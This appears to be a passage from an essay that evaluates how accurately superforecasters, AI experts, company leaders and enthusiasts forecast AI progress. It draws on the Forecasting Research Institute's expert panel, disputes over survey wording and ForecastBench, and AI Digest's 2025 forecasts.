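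Steinhardt had been harsher on experts a year earlier, when he was thinking of remarks researchers had made in hallways. He now thought they forecast better when they wrote down probabilities and had a small reward for accuracy. He provisionally ranked himself level with Metaculus, followed by the tournament's AI specialists, its superforecasters, and the Hypermind forecasters. The ranking rested on two tests, and he judged the tournament forecasts for 2024 by what Metaculus expected in 2023. One participant commented that they had refused to forecast MMLU because they had known GPT-4's score months before the public. Some insiders have information that outsiders can't get, but they may not be free to use it in a forecast.

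These results don't show whose long-range views to trust, because the institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. The comparisons also leave out how widespread the surprise was. Cotra concludes in *Language models surprised us* that researchers, superforecasters and most other people all failed to anticipate the progress of 2022 and 2023.

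### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey that follows the same people until 2028. Its experts are a much broader group than conference authors. At the start, they were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry (20 of them at five leading AI companies), 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

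Including economists and policy specialists made surprisingly little difference to the forecasts. In the first three rounds, the institute made 408 comparisons between the four professions' forecasts and found statistically significant differences in 32 (8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. In 2025, superforecasters also mostly agreed with the experts, and where they disagreed, they tended to expect less progress.

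By spring 2026, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts did on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel when AI would be able to do software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% reliability. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037. Among people who had also answered in 2025, superforecasters had raised their estimate of how important AI would be by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

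The same survey asked about AGI. The institute defined it as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional (better than 90% of their colleagues) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters 2047.

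These dates assume that the panel will recognise AGI this century, which the experts thought 80% likely. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.5 × 0.8). An even chance overall requires a conditional probability of 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the 50% they gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so they would reach it around 2057. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate answers and may not describe any one person.

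By the same measure, superforecasters gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2047. In 2022 they had put the chance of Bostrom's announcement by 2050 at only 20.5%. The definitions and the people differ, but superforecasters seem to have changed their minds a good deal, and they now give dates about as early as the experts'.

### A question about votes

AGI is hard to define, so the institute asks what the panel will agree on, which it can score. In 2025 this method had caused a dispute over how to report the answers to another question. The panel's report said the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The pseudonymous writer titotal pointed out that panellists had been asked to estimate what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030, not how probable the scenario was.

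The probability a panellist gives to rapid progress can be quite different from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. Someone who thinks the panel votes at random could also answer 36%, whatever they believe about AI.

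The institute corrected the wording. It defended the question as one it could score, and said the panel's average opinion was worth forecasting because it was more trustworthy than any single expert's. It added that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings. That seems fair, but it doesn't make the 23% reliable. The question was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster admitted answering it as if it asked for a plain probability. titotal reasonably concluded that we don't know which question most panellists were answering. A commenter also objected that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher, so anyone who expected less progress had no suitable option.

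A later dispute showed that outsiders can also have an interest in the answer. In February 2026 the institute published the panel's forecasts of when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own forecasting test. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary had left out the nuance in the full report. The institute has also reported new results from the test in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment disputed the result in *Not So Fast* and said that AI had not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admitted that the sample was small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has as clear an interest in this question as an AI researcher has in the date of AGI.

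### Company leaders and enthusiasts

In October 2026 Todd compared superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had done better but were still too slow, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. What they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

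Several of the new panel's early forecasts were too low, which supports him on the direction of the errors. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026. That was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. However, most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

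The high ratings for company leaders are harder to accept. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, and it didn't. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, which can still prove right or wrong. Company leaders didn't answer a fixed list of questions, so any ranking of them depends heavily on which statements one chooses. But their record weakens the argument that people with a stake in AI can't be trusted to forecast it, because they have an interest in promising fast progress and progress over this period was fast.

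Todd has a stake in the question, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. He acknowledges that he often mistakenly placed his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, an error he had corrected by the end of 2025. He also credits *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that many readers thought extreme, as one of the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

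Another group that expected HLMI early did well on a fixed list of forecasting questions. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast the year's progress in AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, describes them as mostly junior. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

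| Measure | Best known at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (human expert level = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
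| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

They were close on most of the tests but expected only about half the actual revenue. Even people who believed AGI might be five years away had underestimated how fast companies would start paying for AI. They started from a revenue figure that was already several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that their forecast would still have been well below the actual revenue with an up-to-date figure. They overestimated how much public concern would grow, as it hardly grew at all.

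The enthusiasts forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. About seven months after they made that forecast, Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the institute's panel. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the panellists may have started from a lower measured score. But a self-selected group of junior enthusiasts did at least as well on this test as a carefully recruited panel.

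Their accurate test forecasts are weak evidence that their date for HLMI is also right, because people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive. In its post *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, remarks that accurate test forecasts would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But in the survey, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was not significant.

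### What the outsiders added

Including superforecasters in a 2022 AI forecast would have made it worse. Averaging the two groups equally gives the four AI results a 17% chance, compared with 25% from the specialists alone. Weighting every participant equally would have done even worse if everyone had answered, because superforecasters outnumbered AI specialists about three to one.

The outsiders helped more with green technology, where specialists had been too optimistic. Nobody knew in 2022 which field would disappoint, so a panel might sensibly have included people who doubted progress in both AI and green technology. The median of all the participants' forecasts was also about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But pooling forecasts usually improves accuracy, whoever the forecasters are. Only a comparison between a mixed panel and an equally large panel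 of specialists could show whether the outsiders caused the improvement.

Tetlock's methods have probably been more useful than the superforecasters themselves. Asking precise questions, requiring probabilities, and rewarding accuracy made it possible to show that AI specialists did better than superforecasters on AI questions. Steinhardt thought these conditions had also improved the specialists' forecasts. Surveys such as the one in 2016 had paid participants for their time but not for accuracy.

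The tournament's next large set of results, due in 2030, will include whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the five AI specialists 9%. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' Brier penalty will be only 0.008 lower than the specialists', which would hardly vindicate them. If he does, the specialists' penalty will be 0.15 lower than the superforecasters', but both will be above 0.8.
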